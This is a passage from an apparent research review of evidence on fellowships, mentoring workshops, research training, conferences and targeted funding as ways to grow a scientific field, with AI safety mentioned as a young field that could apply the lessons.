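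Matching can only account for recorded differences, so the estimates are too high if staff noticed promise that neither the score nor the other records captured. The poor results of the reached applicants suggest that staff could not spot such promise. The estimates also depend on which characteristics the researchers match. When one version compared people within the same institute and year and matched them on score alone, the effects fell to 1.5 points for any research grant and 1.0 for an R01, small enough to be due to chance. A modest benefit still seems likely, because the estimates are positive in every version.

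If a fellowship raises the chance of winning an R01 by 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points, it takes about 22 to 38 fellowships to produce one more R01 winner among the applicants, at a cost of roughly $2.6–4.6 million in 2018 prices. That money also pays for two years of research by each fellow. The fact that 19% of fellows later won an R01 would, on its own, suggest a much larger effect.

The best study of a strict cutoff is *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), on the Veni, a €250,000 grant for people who have recently finished a doctorate. The Dutch research council ranks the applicants and funds them from the top until the money runs out. Bol and his colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked rejected applicants.

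The council's mid-career grant later went to 26% of the narrow winners and 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years the winners had raised about €180,000 more, not counting the Veni itself, and by 2018 they were more likely to be full professors (28% against 19%). No other pair of neighbouring ranks differed in this way, so the grant was almost certainly the cause. Yet papers and citations showed no jump at the cutoff. Sociologists call it the Matthew effect when early recognition brings further recognition whether or not the person's work has improved.

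Part of the gap arose because the narrow losers entered fewer competitions. Of the narrow losers, 40% applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Bol and colleagues found that the losers were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad.

Lower application rates explain roughly a third to a half of the gap between the shares of winners (26%) and losers (10%) who won the later grant. Among those who applied, about 44% of winners succeeded (26 / 59) and 25% of losers (10 / 40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15% would have won the later grant (0.59 × 25%), closing about 30% of the gap. If the extra applicants had succeeded as often as the winners did, 52% of the gap would have closed. The range is rough because the people who gave up may have been weaker than those who tried again.

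*Matthew effects and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and Canada. Overall, 26% of early-career winners later got funding from the same funder, compared with 15% of unsuccessful applicants. Among the 1,699 people closest to the cutoffs, the gap shrank to about 3 percentage points, with roughly a 9% chance that the true effect was zero or negative. Few of these funders had a strict cutoff, so the design is weaker than that of the Dutch study, but the range of programmes makes the result less likely to be peculiar to one place.

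The two large studies provide rare evidence of how misleading a success rate can be. In both, the gap between winners and unsuccessful applicants shrinks to between a quarter and a half of its original size when the comparison is made fairer.

| Study | Later outcome | Winners | Losers | Raw gap | Gap in the fairer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heggeness and colleagues | Any NIH research grant | 25.6% | 12.6% | 13.0 points | 4.0–6.3 points |
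| Heggeness and colleagues | An R01 grant | 19.2% | 8.8% | 10.4 points | 2.6–4.6 points |
| *Matthew effects and early-career setbacks in research funding* | A later-career grant | 26% | 15% | 11 points | About 3 points |

The larger study also found that winners had an advantage mainly because they applied more. Within five years, an average applicant had a 36% chance of having applied again after a win and a 29% chance after a loss. Reviewers did not give previous winners better scores, which counts against the idea that an earlier award sways panels. The study did not track applications to other funders, so some of the losers who seem to have given up may have applied elsewhere.

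The effect was less evident at Canada's health research agency, perhaps because the agency offers bridge grants to strong applicants who just miss. Bol and colleagues suggest an even cheaper option, telling applicants how close they came. If discouragement causes much of the harm of rejection, a specific, encouraging letter might provide a useful fraction of a fellowship's benefit, though none of these studies tested this.

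Near-miss data can also make rejection look beneficial when it isn't. In 2019 Wang and colleagues reported that narrow losers who stayed in the competition went on to publish more highly cited work than narrow winners. The larger study found the same pattern only among people who had applied again, and found no difference across all narrow winners and losers. This is probably because rejected applicants tend to reapply only if their work is going well, while winners reapply anyway. An evaluator who compares a programme's alumni only with rejected applicants still visible in the field will make the same mistake and underrate the programme.

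### Grants for moving abroad

The co-authorship data suggest that most researchers write with their co-authors' co-authors. If so, paying people to move between groups might help a field more than paying them to stay where they are. Two studies of grants that sent young researchers abroad come close to testing this.

Non and van Honk, in *Getting off to a flying start?*, studied a Dutch mobility grant. A scientific committee ranked the applicants, and the funder made awards down the list until the budget ran out, which created a sharp cutoff. Non and van Honk found that the grant had no significant effect on leaving academia, the number of papers, citations or the number of co-authors. Baruffaldi et al. (2020), in *Money to move*, also used regression discontinuity to study grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation. These grants led to research stays abroad, which often lasted longer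 than the grant, but did not make permanent migration more likely.

The result on co-authors is disappointing for anyone who hopes to connect a field by moving people, but it isn't decisive. A count of co-authors doesn't measure whether they come from separate clusters, and one tie between two distant groups may do more to connect a field than five within one laboratory. Some of the rejected applicants may also have gone abroad with other funding.

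### Fellowships that change what people work on

Nearly everyone in these studies had chosen a research career before applying, and a programme may do more for people who have not. *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness) followed 3,075 medical graduates who applied to train in research at the NIH between 1965 and 1975, when a place also spared young doctors from service in Vietnam. It compared participants with applicants who had passed the first screening but were not selected, and adjusted for differences in their records. Participants were twice as likely to go into research-focused work.

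The two Dutch studies, by contrast, found no sign that committed scientists who missed a grant left academia more often. A plausible reason for the difference is that a young doctor who missed a place had an excellent alternative in treating patients, while a biologist who missed an F32 usually became a postdoc anyway. Some of the difference may still reflect selection, since the NIH interviewed its trainees before choosing them and could pick those keenest on research. But the size of the effect fits the suggestion from Manne's fellowships that a programme adds most when it brings in people who would otherwise have done something else.

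Almost none of these studies measure whether fellows ended up in a particular subject. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output*, an evaluation of an American programme for cancer researchers, is an exception. Dissemination and implementation research, which studies how to get proven treatments into everyday use, was a young field whose leaders wanted more people. The evaluators compared 55 fellows with 47 unsuccessful applicants. Coders who did not know whose work they were reading judged whether each paper and grant belonged to the field, and fellows had much higher output in it than the unsuccessful applicants.

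This was a small study by the people who ran the programme, and it compared all the fellows with all the unsuccessful applicants, not just the borderline cases. Judging by the NIH data, selection probably explains a good part of such a gap. The outcome measure is still better than those in the bigger studies, because a fellow's papers on other subjects do nothing for the field that paid for the training.

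### Careers and headcounts

A fellowship can keep its winner in science while the number of scientists stays the same. The NIH's budget limits how many R01 grants it can award, so if fellows win more of them, other applicants probably win fewer. The same is true of the Dutch mid-career grants and, to some degree, of professorships. If every additional professorship that went to a narrow Veni winner would otherwise have gone to a narrow loser, the study would still have found a 9-point effect, even though the universities employed no more professors.

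Displacement is probably worse in near-miss comparisons than in most others, because the winners and losers are similar people of the same age who want the same jobs. Their similarity also makes these comparisons good for measuring selection.

The size of a field can depend only loosely on its fellowships, as American biomedicine shows. Active F32 awards fell by 22% between 1998 and 2008, but new biomedical doctorates rose by a third between 2000 and 2008, from 5,838 a year to 7,797. Heggeness and colleagues attribute the increase in doctorates to the doubling of federal research money around the turn of the century. That money paid for students and postdocs through ordinary grants, so laboratories could fill their positions without more fellowships.

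A fellowship could have a larger or smaller effect in a young field than in biomedicine. It could keep more people in the field, because rejected applicants may have no mentor with a grant to employ them and so be more likely to leave. But there may also be no equivalent of the R01 for fellows to win afterwards, in which case many will leave two years later. An AI safety programme could find out which is true of its own applicants if it kept their scores and followed the people it rejected. It would also need to ask who would otherwise have filled the fellows' later jobs, which none of these studies attempted.

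## Experiments on mentoring, short courses and meetings

Comparing fellowship winners with applicants who narrowly missed out measures the combined effect of money, mentoring, teaching and the company of other researchers, so it can't show which parts a funder should keep. Economists have studied several of these parts separately. Some assigned places at a workshop or meeting by lottery, and others used outside events such as a military draft and a hurricane.

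### A two-day mentoring workshop

The best trial of academic mentoring tested CeMENT, a workshop that the American Economic Association first ran in 2004 for female assistant professors in research departments. Assistant professors in the United States usually have several years to win tenure, a permanent post. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) cites a 14-percentage-point gap in tenure between women and men in economics with similar publications and citations.

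The workshop lasts two days and follows the association's annual meeting. Between 40 and 50 women attend, in groups of four or five who work in the same area, with one or two senior women as mentors. Each participant circulates a paper or grant proposal beforehand, and the group spends about an hour on it. In other sessions the mentors talk about publishing, grants, teaching, how tenure decisions work and how to balance work with life outside it.

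More than 80 women applied for each of the early workshops. The organisers sorted them by research area and drew lots within each area. Of eight labour economists, for example, five might attend and three would form the comparison group. Participants gave the workshop an average rating of 6.63 out of 7. Many programmes have only ratings like these as evidence, but the lottery allowed a much better test of the workshop's effects.

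Blau and colleagues reported early results for 217 women from the first three workshops. After one year the workshops seemed to have had little effect, which is unsurprising because papers and grants take a long time. Only the 2004 group had reached five years. By then, its participants had about three more publications than the comparison group and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal. In the 2006 lottery, every applicant from a top-ten department won a place by chance, so the 2004 results are more convincing, though they come from only 79 women.

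Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, followed 365 women from the six workshops held between 2004 and 2014 and recorded where they worked in autumn 2018. Of the 163 women who lost the lottery, 28 reapplied and attended later, so a simple comparison of winners and losers would understate any effect of attending. Ginther and colleagues corrected for this by scaling up the difference between the two groups, much as a fuzzy regression discontinuity does.

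They found that the workshop raised the chance of having a tenured or tenure-track job by 11 percentage points (the average for the whole sample was 74%). It lowered the chance of working outside academia by 9.5 points. Participants also published 1.6 more papers before tenure (the average was 7.3).

The results on tenure itself are more mixed. The workshop made women 9.3 points more likely to have tenure in one of the world's top 50 economics departments, but 12 points less likely to have it in an unranked department. Its estimated effect on having tenure anywhere was −5 points, with a plausible range from about −17 to +6. Subtracting that estimate from the one for all tenured and tenure-track jobs implies that participants were about 16 points more likely to be in tenure-track jobs without tenure. So if the workshop kept women in academia, it had not yet led to more tenured posts, even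 though all the women had finished their doctorates at least seven years earlier.

The 11-point effect is also imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 22 points. Ginther and colleagues tested nine career outcomes, and the trial began before the association had a registry where they could have named the main one in advance. Their main estimates do not adjust for the unlucky 2006 draw, which probably inflates the result for top departments a little. Still, two days of mentoring cost so little that even an effect of three or four points would be excellent value.

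The trial does not show whether the workshop increased the number of economists. As with the Dutch professorships in the previous section, some of the participants' jobs would otherwise have gone to other people. Ginther and colleagues stress that many women in economics struggle to find mentors and build networks, so the workshop might do less for people who already get good advice. But about 62% of the women in the first three groups already had a mentor when they applied, so the workshop evidently offered something that many of those mentors did not.

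### What happened to the cohort

Most CeMENT participants did not go on to work together, although people who organise cohorts usually hope that members will. Ginther and Na (2021), in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, studied 512 women who had applied to workshops up to 2016. Participants gained about three more co-authors before tenure than the comparison group, a rise of 51%, but very few of these were people they had met at the workshop. The 512 women published 3,161 papers before tenure, and only 20 of these came from workshop contacts, 13 written with other members of the cohort and seven with mentors.

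This supports the sociologists' prediction that a single workshop should lead to few lasting collaborations. The contacts may still have been useful, because co-authorship records don't include friends who read drafts or give advice. Blau and colleagues heard from many participants who had stayed in touch.

Ginther and Na think the workshop worked mainly by giving people information and advice, because its effect on papers in top journals was just as strong after they adjusted for the number of co-authors. This is some evidence for their view, but the adjustment could mislead. The workshop itself changed how many co-authors people had, so participants and non-participants with equal numbers of co-authors may differ in other ways. If Ginther and Na are right, the most useful part was having a senior person explain how the profession works, which a programme could provide without a cohort.

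### Mentors with inside knowledge

If advice matters, mentors with knowledge that others lack should be especially valuable. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research in all fields except medicine, borrows roughly a third of its programme directors from universities, usually for about two years. These "rotators" run the peer review of grant proposals and often help decide which to fund. They then return to their departments, some of which have just hired assistant professors.

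Hoenen and Kolympiris (2020), in *The value of insiders as mentors*, followed 210 new assistant professors in 64 departments to which a rotator returned. Nobody had assigned rotators to departments at random, so Hoenen and Kolympiris used three comparison groups:

- 25 people who had joined a rotator's department but did not overlap with the returning rotator
- 104 people who had the same doctoral advisers as the new professors but took jobs in departments without a rotator
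- 60 people in neighbouring departments of the same universities

In the two years after a rotator returned, the new professors raised about $200,000 more from the NSF than people who had missed the rotator, or nearly half of an average first grant. The gain was smaller when compared with people who had the same advisers, so some of the $200,000 probably reflects differences in the researchers themselves.

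The rotators' advice probably helped the professors, because those with more helpful rotators gained more. Hoenen and Kolympiris rated each rotator's helpfulness from the acknowledgements in dissertations the rotator had supervised. New professors in departments with the most helpful tenth of rotators raised about $1.14 million over the next five years, compared with $684,000 in the other departments.

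The benefit faded after two years, perhaps partly because winners were busy with the work they had promised. The advice may also have gone out of date as the NSF's priorities changed. People hired in the year the rotator returned raised about $130,000 in the year after they were hired, compared with about $70,000 for people hired a year later. A programme that relies on inside knowledge may therefore need a steady supply of recent insiders.

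The rotators' colleagues won more small and medium grants but did not win more grants above $1 million, and Hoenen and Kolympiris infer that rotators advise young researchers to avoid risk. They also found preliminary signs that the young researchers moved towards subjects that the rotator's part of the NSF had recently funded. So mentors may be able to influence what newcomers work on, which is what a field-builder wants. But a mentor who mainly knows what existing funders like will probably steer people towards established subjects.

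As with the NIH's grants, these researchers gained mostly at the expense of other applicants. Hoenen and Kolympiris estimate that rotators' influence on junior colleagues accounts for $49 million a year of NSF grants, about 1% of the money the NSF awards for research.

### Two or three years of research training

CeMENT's participants and the rotators' colleagues had already chosen academic careers, unlike many of the young doctors who trained at the NIH during the Vietnam War.

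Doctors with little interest in research applied to train at the NIH to avoid the war, and the trainees later jokingly called themselves the "Yellow Berets", after the army's Green Berets. According to anecdotal accounts, close to 80% of eligible medical graduates applied in 1971. When the draft ended, the NIH could not fill its places. The trainees did research under NIH scientists for two or three years and could take evening courses in basic science.

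Azoulay and colleagues compared 1,929 doctors who attended with 1,146 who reached the interview stage but did not attend. When they report that attendees were "twice as likely" to choose research, they mean the odds, not the probability. After training, 69% of attendees and 46% of the others took a research job. Adjusting for medical school, earlier publications and other records reduced the gap from 23 to 17 percentage points.

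The difference lasted for whole careers. Azoulay and colleagues followed the doctors until 2017, when the youngest was 65, and found an effect of similar size on the last jobs they held. Attendees published about 68% more papers after their training, again with adjustment. They also trained more successors, whom a specialty needs if it is to outlast its founders. On average, an attendee trained 0.76 people who went on to win the NIH's standard research grant, compared with 0.21 for a non-attendee. Those two figures are unadjusted, and adjustment cut the study's estimates of research output by a quarter to a half.

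The training also affected what kind of research people did. Attendees wrote more papers that connected laboratory work with the treatment of patients, a style the NIH encouraged. Azoulay and colleagues argue that interviewers could hardly have selected people for their aptitude for this style, so the training must explain some of the difference. This is one of the few findings in the literature to suggest that a programme can change a person's research direction for decades.

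Selection is still the main worry, because attendees had stronger academic records and interviewers may have noticed promise that the records do not show. But one selector recalled that choosing was extremely difficult because few applicants had done research. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed he got in largely because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet. The effect on publications was at least as large among the 60% of applicants who had not yet published. Azoulay and colleagues calculated that unrecorded differences between the two groups would have to matter considerably more than the recorded ones to account for the results.

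The researchers also tried to use the draft lottery, which ranked young men by birth date, as a source of random variation. This would have made the study much stronger, but men whose numbers were called were no more likely to attend, perhaps because medical students could often postpone service. The evidence therefore depends on adjusting for differences between those who attended and those who did not.

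Doctors who stayed for three years published 106% more than non-attendees, while those who stayed for two published 49% more. After two years, the laboratories knew which doctors were good at research and presumably encouraged them to stay, so the extra year may not explain the difference.

Many doctors in the comparison group, whom the NIH had turned down, got research training at other academic hospitals, and only one appears to have served in Vietnam. Attendees spent only six months longer in training overall. The 17 points are therefore mostly the effect of training at the NIH rather than elsewhere, and a doctor with no other access to research might have gained more. The effect on publications was smaller for later applicants, possibly because other institutions had begun to offer good training. A programme in a young field may likewise have its largest effect while few other programmes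 offer similar training.

### A course for judges

Short courses cost far less than two years in a laboratory, and Henry Manne's economics course for judges gives unusually good evidence of what a short course can change. Almost half of all federal judges attended it between 1976 and 1999. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) compared each judge's decisions before and after attendance, using published opinions from the federal appeals courts and one million criminal sentences.

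Judges chose whether to apply, so those who attended may have differed from those who did not. Comparing each judge before and after the course removes any difference that stays constant. A judge might still have applied just as their views were changing, but the course regularly had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied, so when they attended depended partly on how many others had applied first.

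Ash and colleagues found that after the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. The judges also favoured looser enforcement of antitrust law, which limits monopolies and cartels, and imposed more and longer prison sentences. An early version of the study, quoted in The Intercept (2018), found a "sharp and sudden increase" in votes against labour and environmental regulators. If the judges had simply been growing more conservative over time, the change would probably have been more gradual. In a working paper, Ash and colleagues found that judges who had not taken the course picked up economic language from colleagues who had.

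So a short course can change how experienced professionals do their jobs, and some of what they learn can spread to colleagues. But changing practitioners' ideas is much easier than creating researchers. The judges already had secure jobs and a stream of cases in which to apply what they learned, and they used ideas that economists had already worked out. Someone who enters a research field has to learn enough to produce new ideas, find a supervisor and an employer, and usually give up another career.

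A course for practitioners can help a field even if it adds no researchers. Lawyers who appear before judges with an interest in economics have a reason to learn economics, and law schools then have a reason to hire people who can teach it. A course on AI risk for civil servants might similarly create demand for AI safety research. An evaluator of such a course should look for changes in what officials ask for and how they make decisions, and should not count the officials as new members of the field.

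Ash and colleagues measured whether the rulings changed but did not assess whether they improved. A persuasive course spreads its teachers' mistakes as well as their insights, and the risk of spreading mistakes is greater in a young field where experts still disagree about the basics.

### Meetings

Cohorts and conferences also let researchers meet potential collaborators. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of such meetings at Harvard Medical School in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. As part of a grant competition, they randomly assigned researchers to 90-minute sessions where people shared information about their work, then observed who applied for the grants together.

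Sharing a session raised the chance that a given pair would apply together from 0.16% to 0.28%. This is a 75% increase, but it means only one extra joint application for about every 830 pairs. A session of 30 people contains 435 pairs (30 × 29 / 2), so it would produce about half an extra application on average, or one for about every 86 hours of researchers' time. That time would be well spent if many of the applications led to successful projects, but a joint application is only an early sign of a collaboration.

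The experiment is good evidence that researchers miss possible partners even in their own institution. The sessions had a larger effect on pairs in the same specialisation, so random mixing may not be enough if an organiser wants to connect distant parts of a field.

In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used the cancellation to estimate what a large conference contributes. It applied a difference-in-differences analysis to data on 17,467 academics. This method compares the change in an outcome among people affected by an event with the change among similar people it did not affect. The cancellation reduced an academic's likelihood of writing an article with another attendee by 16%.

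*Lost in the storm*, a Times Higher Education report on an earlier version of the study, estimates that people due to attend would have written 624 joint papers after the conference had it not been cancelled. They published 548, which is 76 fewer. That is a modest loss for a national conference, and most of the expected collaborations happened without the meeting. Researchers usually have other ways to meet, so a conference's list of joint papers greatly overstates its effect.

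The losses were greatest among people who worked far apart on closely related research. A young field often has such people, in small groups at different universities. A conference may help them more than it helps political scientists, especially if they have no other annual meeting. It would probably help less with groups that stay apart because they use different methods or disagree about which problems matter.

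Conferences also bring papers to readers. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) used the same cancellation to study 29,142 papers and found that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. An earlier version estimated a gain of 15–17 downloads within two years. Times Higher Education reported that the extra downloads went mainly to newcomers and researchers at lower-tier institutions. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to help newcomers into a field, but readers have limited time, and some of them may have read and cited these papers instead of others.

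### How the effects compare

| Component | Study | Comparison | Main effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day mentoring workshop | Ginther and colleagues | Lottery | 11 points more likely to have a tenured or tenure-track job | Present 4–14 years later |
| Advice from a former NSF official | Hoenen and Kolympiris | Three groups of similar new professors | About $200,000 more in grants | Faded after two years |
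| Two or three years of research training | Azoulay and colleagues | Interviewed applicants who did not attend | 17 points more likely to start in a research job | Lasted whole careers |
| Economics course for judges | Ash and colleagues | Same judges before attendance | More economic language and more rulings against regulators | Appeared soon after the course |
| 90-minute meeting | Boudreau and colleagues | Random assignment to sessions | Joint applications per pair up from 0.16% to 0.28% | Measured in one grant competition |
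| Annual conference | Campos and colleagues | Cancelled meeting | 16% lower likelihood of joint papers without it | Measured in later publications |

The six effects are in different units, so ranking them all by size would mean little, but two of them concern jobs in research. Taken literally, the effect of two or three years at the NIH was only about one and a half times that of two days at CeMENT, which is hard to believe. The NIH's rejected applicants often found similar training elsewhere, which reduced the measured benefit, while most women who lost the CeMENT lottery never attended the workshop. The CeMENT estimate may also be too high by chance. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that a two-day workshop is nearly as good as a fellowship.

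Mentoring has the strongest evidence, because CeMENT combined a lottery with a long follow-up and measured careers. The evidence on meetings is also good, but the effects are small and concern joint work rather than careers. Long research training had the largest and most lasting effects on who became a researcher, although the evidence comes from a weaker design than a lottery. Of the six, it is also the closest to what a fellowship offers someone new to a field. A funder who could afford only one more experiment would learn most from a lottery for places in such a programme, because no randomised study here tests the biggest promised benefit.

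None of these researchers followed a field from its start. They studied economics, medicine, law, political science and NSF-funded sciences, all of which already had employers and professional careers. CeMENT's mentors could explain how to get tenure because universities had tenured posts. The NIH's trainees also had good prospects, because the number of faculty in American medical schools more than doubled between 1975 and 2005.

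## Studies of money directed at a research topic

Most of the studies so far test whether a programme turned people into researchers or helped them stay in research. A funder who wants to grow a field also needs those people to work on its subject, and to keep working on it once they can choose their own topics. Economists have approached this by studying topics instead of careers, looking at how scientists respond when a government funds or restricts research on a subject, and at what happens to a subject when its leading researcher dies.

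### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Scientists who apply to the NIH can usually propose any topic within its broad mission. The NIH also issues calls for proposals on specific topics, with money set aside for them, partly to encourage research in neglected fields. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research direction.

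Myers compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier papers, using a program that gives extra weight to rare terms that appear in both. This produced about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. Myers then estimated how much the chance of applying rose with similarity and with money, allowing for the number of rivals a scientist could expect. The two effects together give an exchange rate:

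ε = (∂V/∂p) / (∂V/∂s)

Here V is the value to the scientist of applying, p is the money on offer and s is the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work. If ε is small, a lot of extra money makes up for only a little lost similarity.

Myers found that moving a scientist a small distance from their past work, one standard deviation, took a fourfold increase in expected funding. The standard deviation is based on how much grant applications vary in their similarity to the applicant's past work. In the abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the difference at $1 million a year. If that is the extra money in a fourfold increase, a scientist who would do a project closer to their past work for about $330,000 a year would want about $1.3 million a year to do the more distant one.

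One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in the same species. Testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, in those monkeys would be about one standard deviation further away. Most moves into a new field are presumably much larger.

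Myers suggests several reasons for the high price. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and scientists' specialised knowledge loses value when they change topics. Scientists also prefer some topics to others, and their past work affects which new ideas they notice and how they judge them.

A funder does not have to pay this price to every scientist, because some already work close to the subject. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So a call on a set topic attracts a few scientists who already do similar work and need little persuading, and hardly anyone else.

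The estimate may be too high or too low. NIH staff told Myers that they write calls for proposals to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, so the estimate may include extra money needed to draw scientists to unpopular subjects. But members of Congress also press for research on particular diseases, often ones with good scientific prospects, which could make the estimate too low.

In 2018 Myers judged that directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits, but by 2020 thought that the extra cost of directing research might be more than offset, because the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive. ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, citing the working paper, reports that these grants raised publications by 16–24%, and that Myers concluded they created more science but not better. A full account would also subtract the value of the research these scientists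 would otherwise have done, which would probably have been good if they were unusually productive.

### Young and established researchers

If equipment and specialised knowledge explain most of the cost, recruiting people who have neither should be much cheaper. At the NIH's rate of about $60,000 a year for a postdoctoral fellow, the extra $1 million that one established scientist would want to change direction slightly could support about 16 fellows for a year. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because a grant of that size also pays a laboratory's staff, and the fellows would need supervisors.

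Calls for proposals do not seem to be a good way to reach new researchers. In the data Myers used to study productivity, new investigators submitted 19.5% of the applications that answered calls and 25.9% of those in open competition. A new researcher may have only one line of research to propose, and few calls will match it.

Changing subject also carries risks for researchers who have already started their careers. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) cites evidence that frequent topic switching lowers researchers' productivity early in their careers and raises it later. It also cites a finding that a slight change of focus can help postdocs who are about to look for faculty jobs. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) notes earlier research on bigger moves, which found that even established researchers lost productivity when they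 moved between disciplines.

The best time to recruit someone is therefore probably before they have specialised, so that they don't have to switch subjects. A tenured professor from a neighbouring subject costs more but can get through a few years with few publications, and can supervise students. The person most at risk is a postdoc who has a few papers in the old subject and none in the new one, and who must look for a job in two years. A short fellowship that persuades this postdoc to switch may benefit the funder more than the fellow, unless longer support or a job follows.

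This is an inference from several studies that each measured something else. Myers's applicants all had publications, so nobody has yet estimated in the same way how much money it takes to influence a student's first choice of subject.

### Stem cell research after 2001

The United States government did roughly the opposite when it limited funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists were eager to pursue. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues isolated them in 1998. A biotechnology company helped pay for the work, because Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. In 2000 the NIH invited proposals for research on the cells, but it made no grants before George W. Bush became president.

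In August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could support research only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, but only in a laboratory physically separate from any federally funded work. The policy gave the subject its first clear route to federal grants, but it disappointed scientists. Few of the existing lines were of much use for treating patients, because mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

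Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the policy's effect by counting later papers that cited the main pre-policy papers on human embryonic stem cells. Almost any later work in the area would have to cite at least one of them. For comparison, they used papers on RNA interference, a breakthrough in biology from the same period that the policy did not affect. The change in citations to the RNA interference papers gave an estimate of how American stem cell research would have grown under a different policy.

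Suppose American papers citing the stem cell work rise from 100 a year to 120, while those citing the RNA interference work rise from 100 to 190. Stem cell research would have grown, but it would be 37% below the 190 papers a year expected if it had grown as much as RNA interference research (70 / 190).

Furman and colleagues found a shortfall of 35–40% in American stem cell research, which clearly declined relative to stem cell research in other countries. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research largely caught up between 2004 and 2007.

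Only researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely. Harvard and several other leading institutions raised money from private donors, and total private funding seems to have roughly matched public funding. Americans with foreign co-authors also fell behind less, because countries such as Britain, Israel and Singapore allowed work on new cell lines. State governments promised money too, but this can't explain how the recovery began, because no state made grants for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005.

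The comparison with RNA interference accounts well for general trends, such as the growth of science in Asia. It shows less reliably where discouraged scientists went, because the method cannot track anyone who moves to an entirely new line of research. The study also covers only one subject, and an unusual one. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to find ways around a restriction when the subject was exciting, other money was available and most scientists disagreed with the policy, and all three were true here.

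The quick fall is partly encouraging for a funder, because it suggests that conditions on money can change what a field produces within a year or two. But the recovery suggests that a new funder may be paying for research that would have happened anyway, since scientists at the best universities will often find money elsewhere for work they already want to do. The same grant may add more at a less famous university, where researchers have fewer donors to ask.

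### When a field loses its star

Factors other than money also keep people out of a subject. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, compares the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists lived. Early deaths are largely unrelated to how promising a field is, so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment.

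After a star scientist died, former collaborators published fewer papers in the scientist's field, while the number of papers by everyone else rose by about 8% on average. Many of the additional papers came from newcomers to the field. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Myers interprets the stars' deaths as removing barriers to entry, such as strong competition or gatekeepers. Azoulay and his co-authors found little sign that the stars had used control over journals or grants to block rivals, so outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge them. But fewer outsiders entered the field where the star's surviving colleagues formed a close group or held influential positions.

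A tight network can thus support its members and discourage everyone else. The deaths suggest that ties to a highly productive scientist, of the kind Diana Crane described, are valuable, since work in the field suffers when they break, but that such ties may also keep out ideas from outsiders. A fellowship that uses the same few mentors every year will probably give its fellows excellent connections. It may also give the whole field one view of which problems matter, and people who disagree may not apply.

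The losses among collaborators may be smaller than they appear, because the study counted only papers in the star's own field and some collaborators may have been just as productive on other subjects. The study also identified entrants by their publications, so it missed outsiders who tried to enter and failed.

### When the money stops

Scientists who take up a subject only for the funding may leave when it ends. Many winners of the NIH's targeted grants returned to their earlier interests after the award, according to ACSH's summary of the working paper. Myers thought lasting change would probably take much larger and more sustained spending. The analysis followed scientists for five years after the award decision, and these grants typically last about four, so it covers only about a year after a typical grant ends.

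The return on research funding depends heavily on how many scientists stay in the subject after the funding ends. Suppose a programme pays 20 scientists to work on a subject for four years. If all of them then leave, the subject has gained 80 working years. If only five stay for another 16 years, it gains 80 more, and the funder gets twice as much work for the same money. This calculation leaves out any students the five may train.

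Even a pause in funding can do damage. Tham (2020) studied NIH grants that were renewed late. In the two years around the delay, the affected laboratories cut their monthly spending by over 20% on average and by over 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to employees. Laboratories with other grants could protect their staff to some extent, but a young field may have only one or two funders, as AI safety largely does. Employees are often the junior researchers whom a field-builder has just recruited, and some will take another job before the money returns.

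The stem cell scientists behaved quite differently from the winners of targeted grants. When they lost an expected source of money, many looked for another, presumably because they thought the subject was the best thing they could work on. If former grantees apply elsewhere for money to continue the same work, that may be a useful early sign that the research will last. A funder can observe this years before it stops funding the topic, and it is more informative than a count of papers written on its grants.

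Neither Myers nor Tham studied what happened to a research topic after its main funder left permanently. A late renewal is much less disruptive than a closed programme, and a scientist who returns to an old topic when one grant ends might have stayed with the new one if a second grant had been available. The evidence that scientists return to their old topics is therefore suggestive, but it is little help in estimating how many would remain in a field after ten years of steady support.

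### Fields without departments or journals

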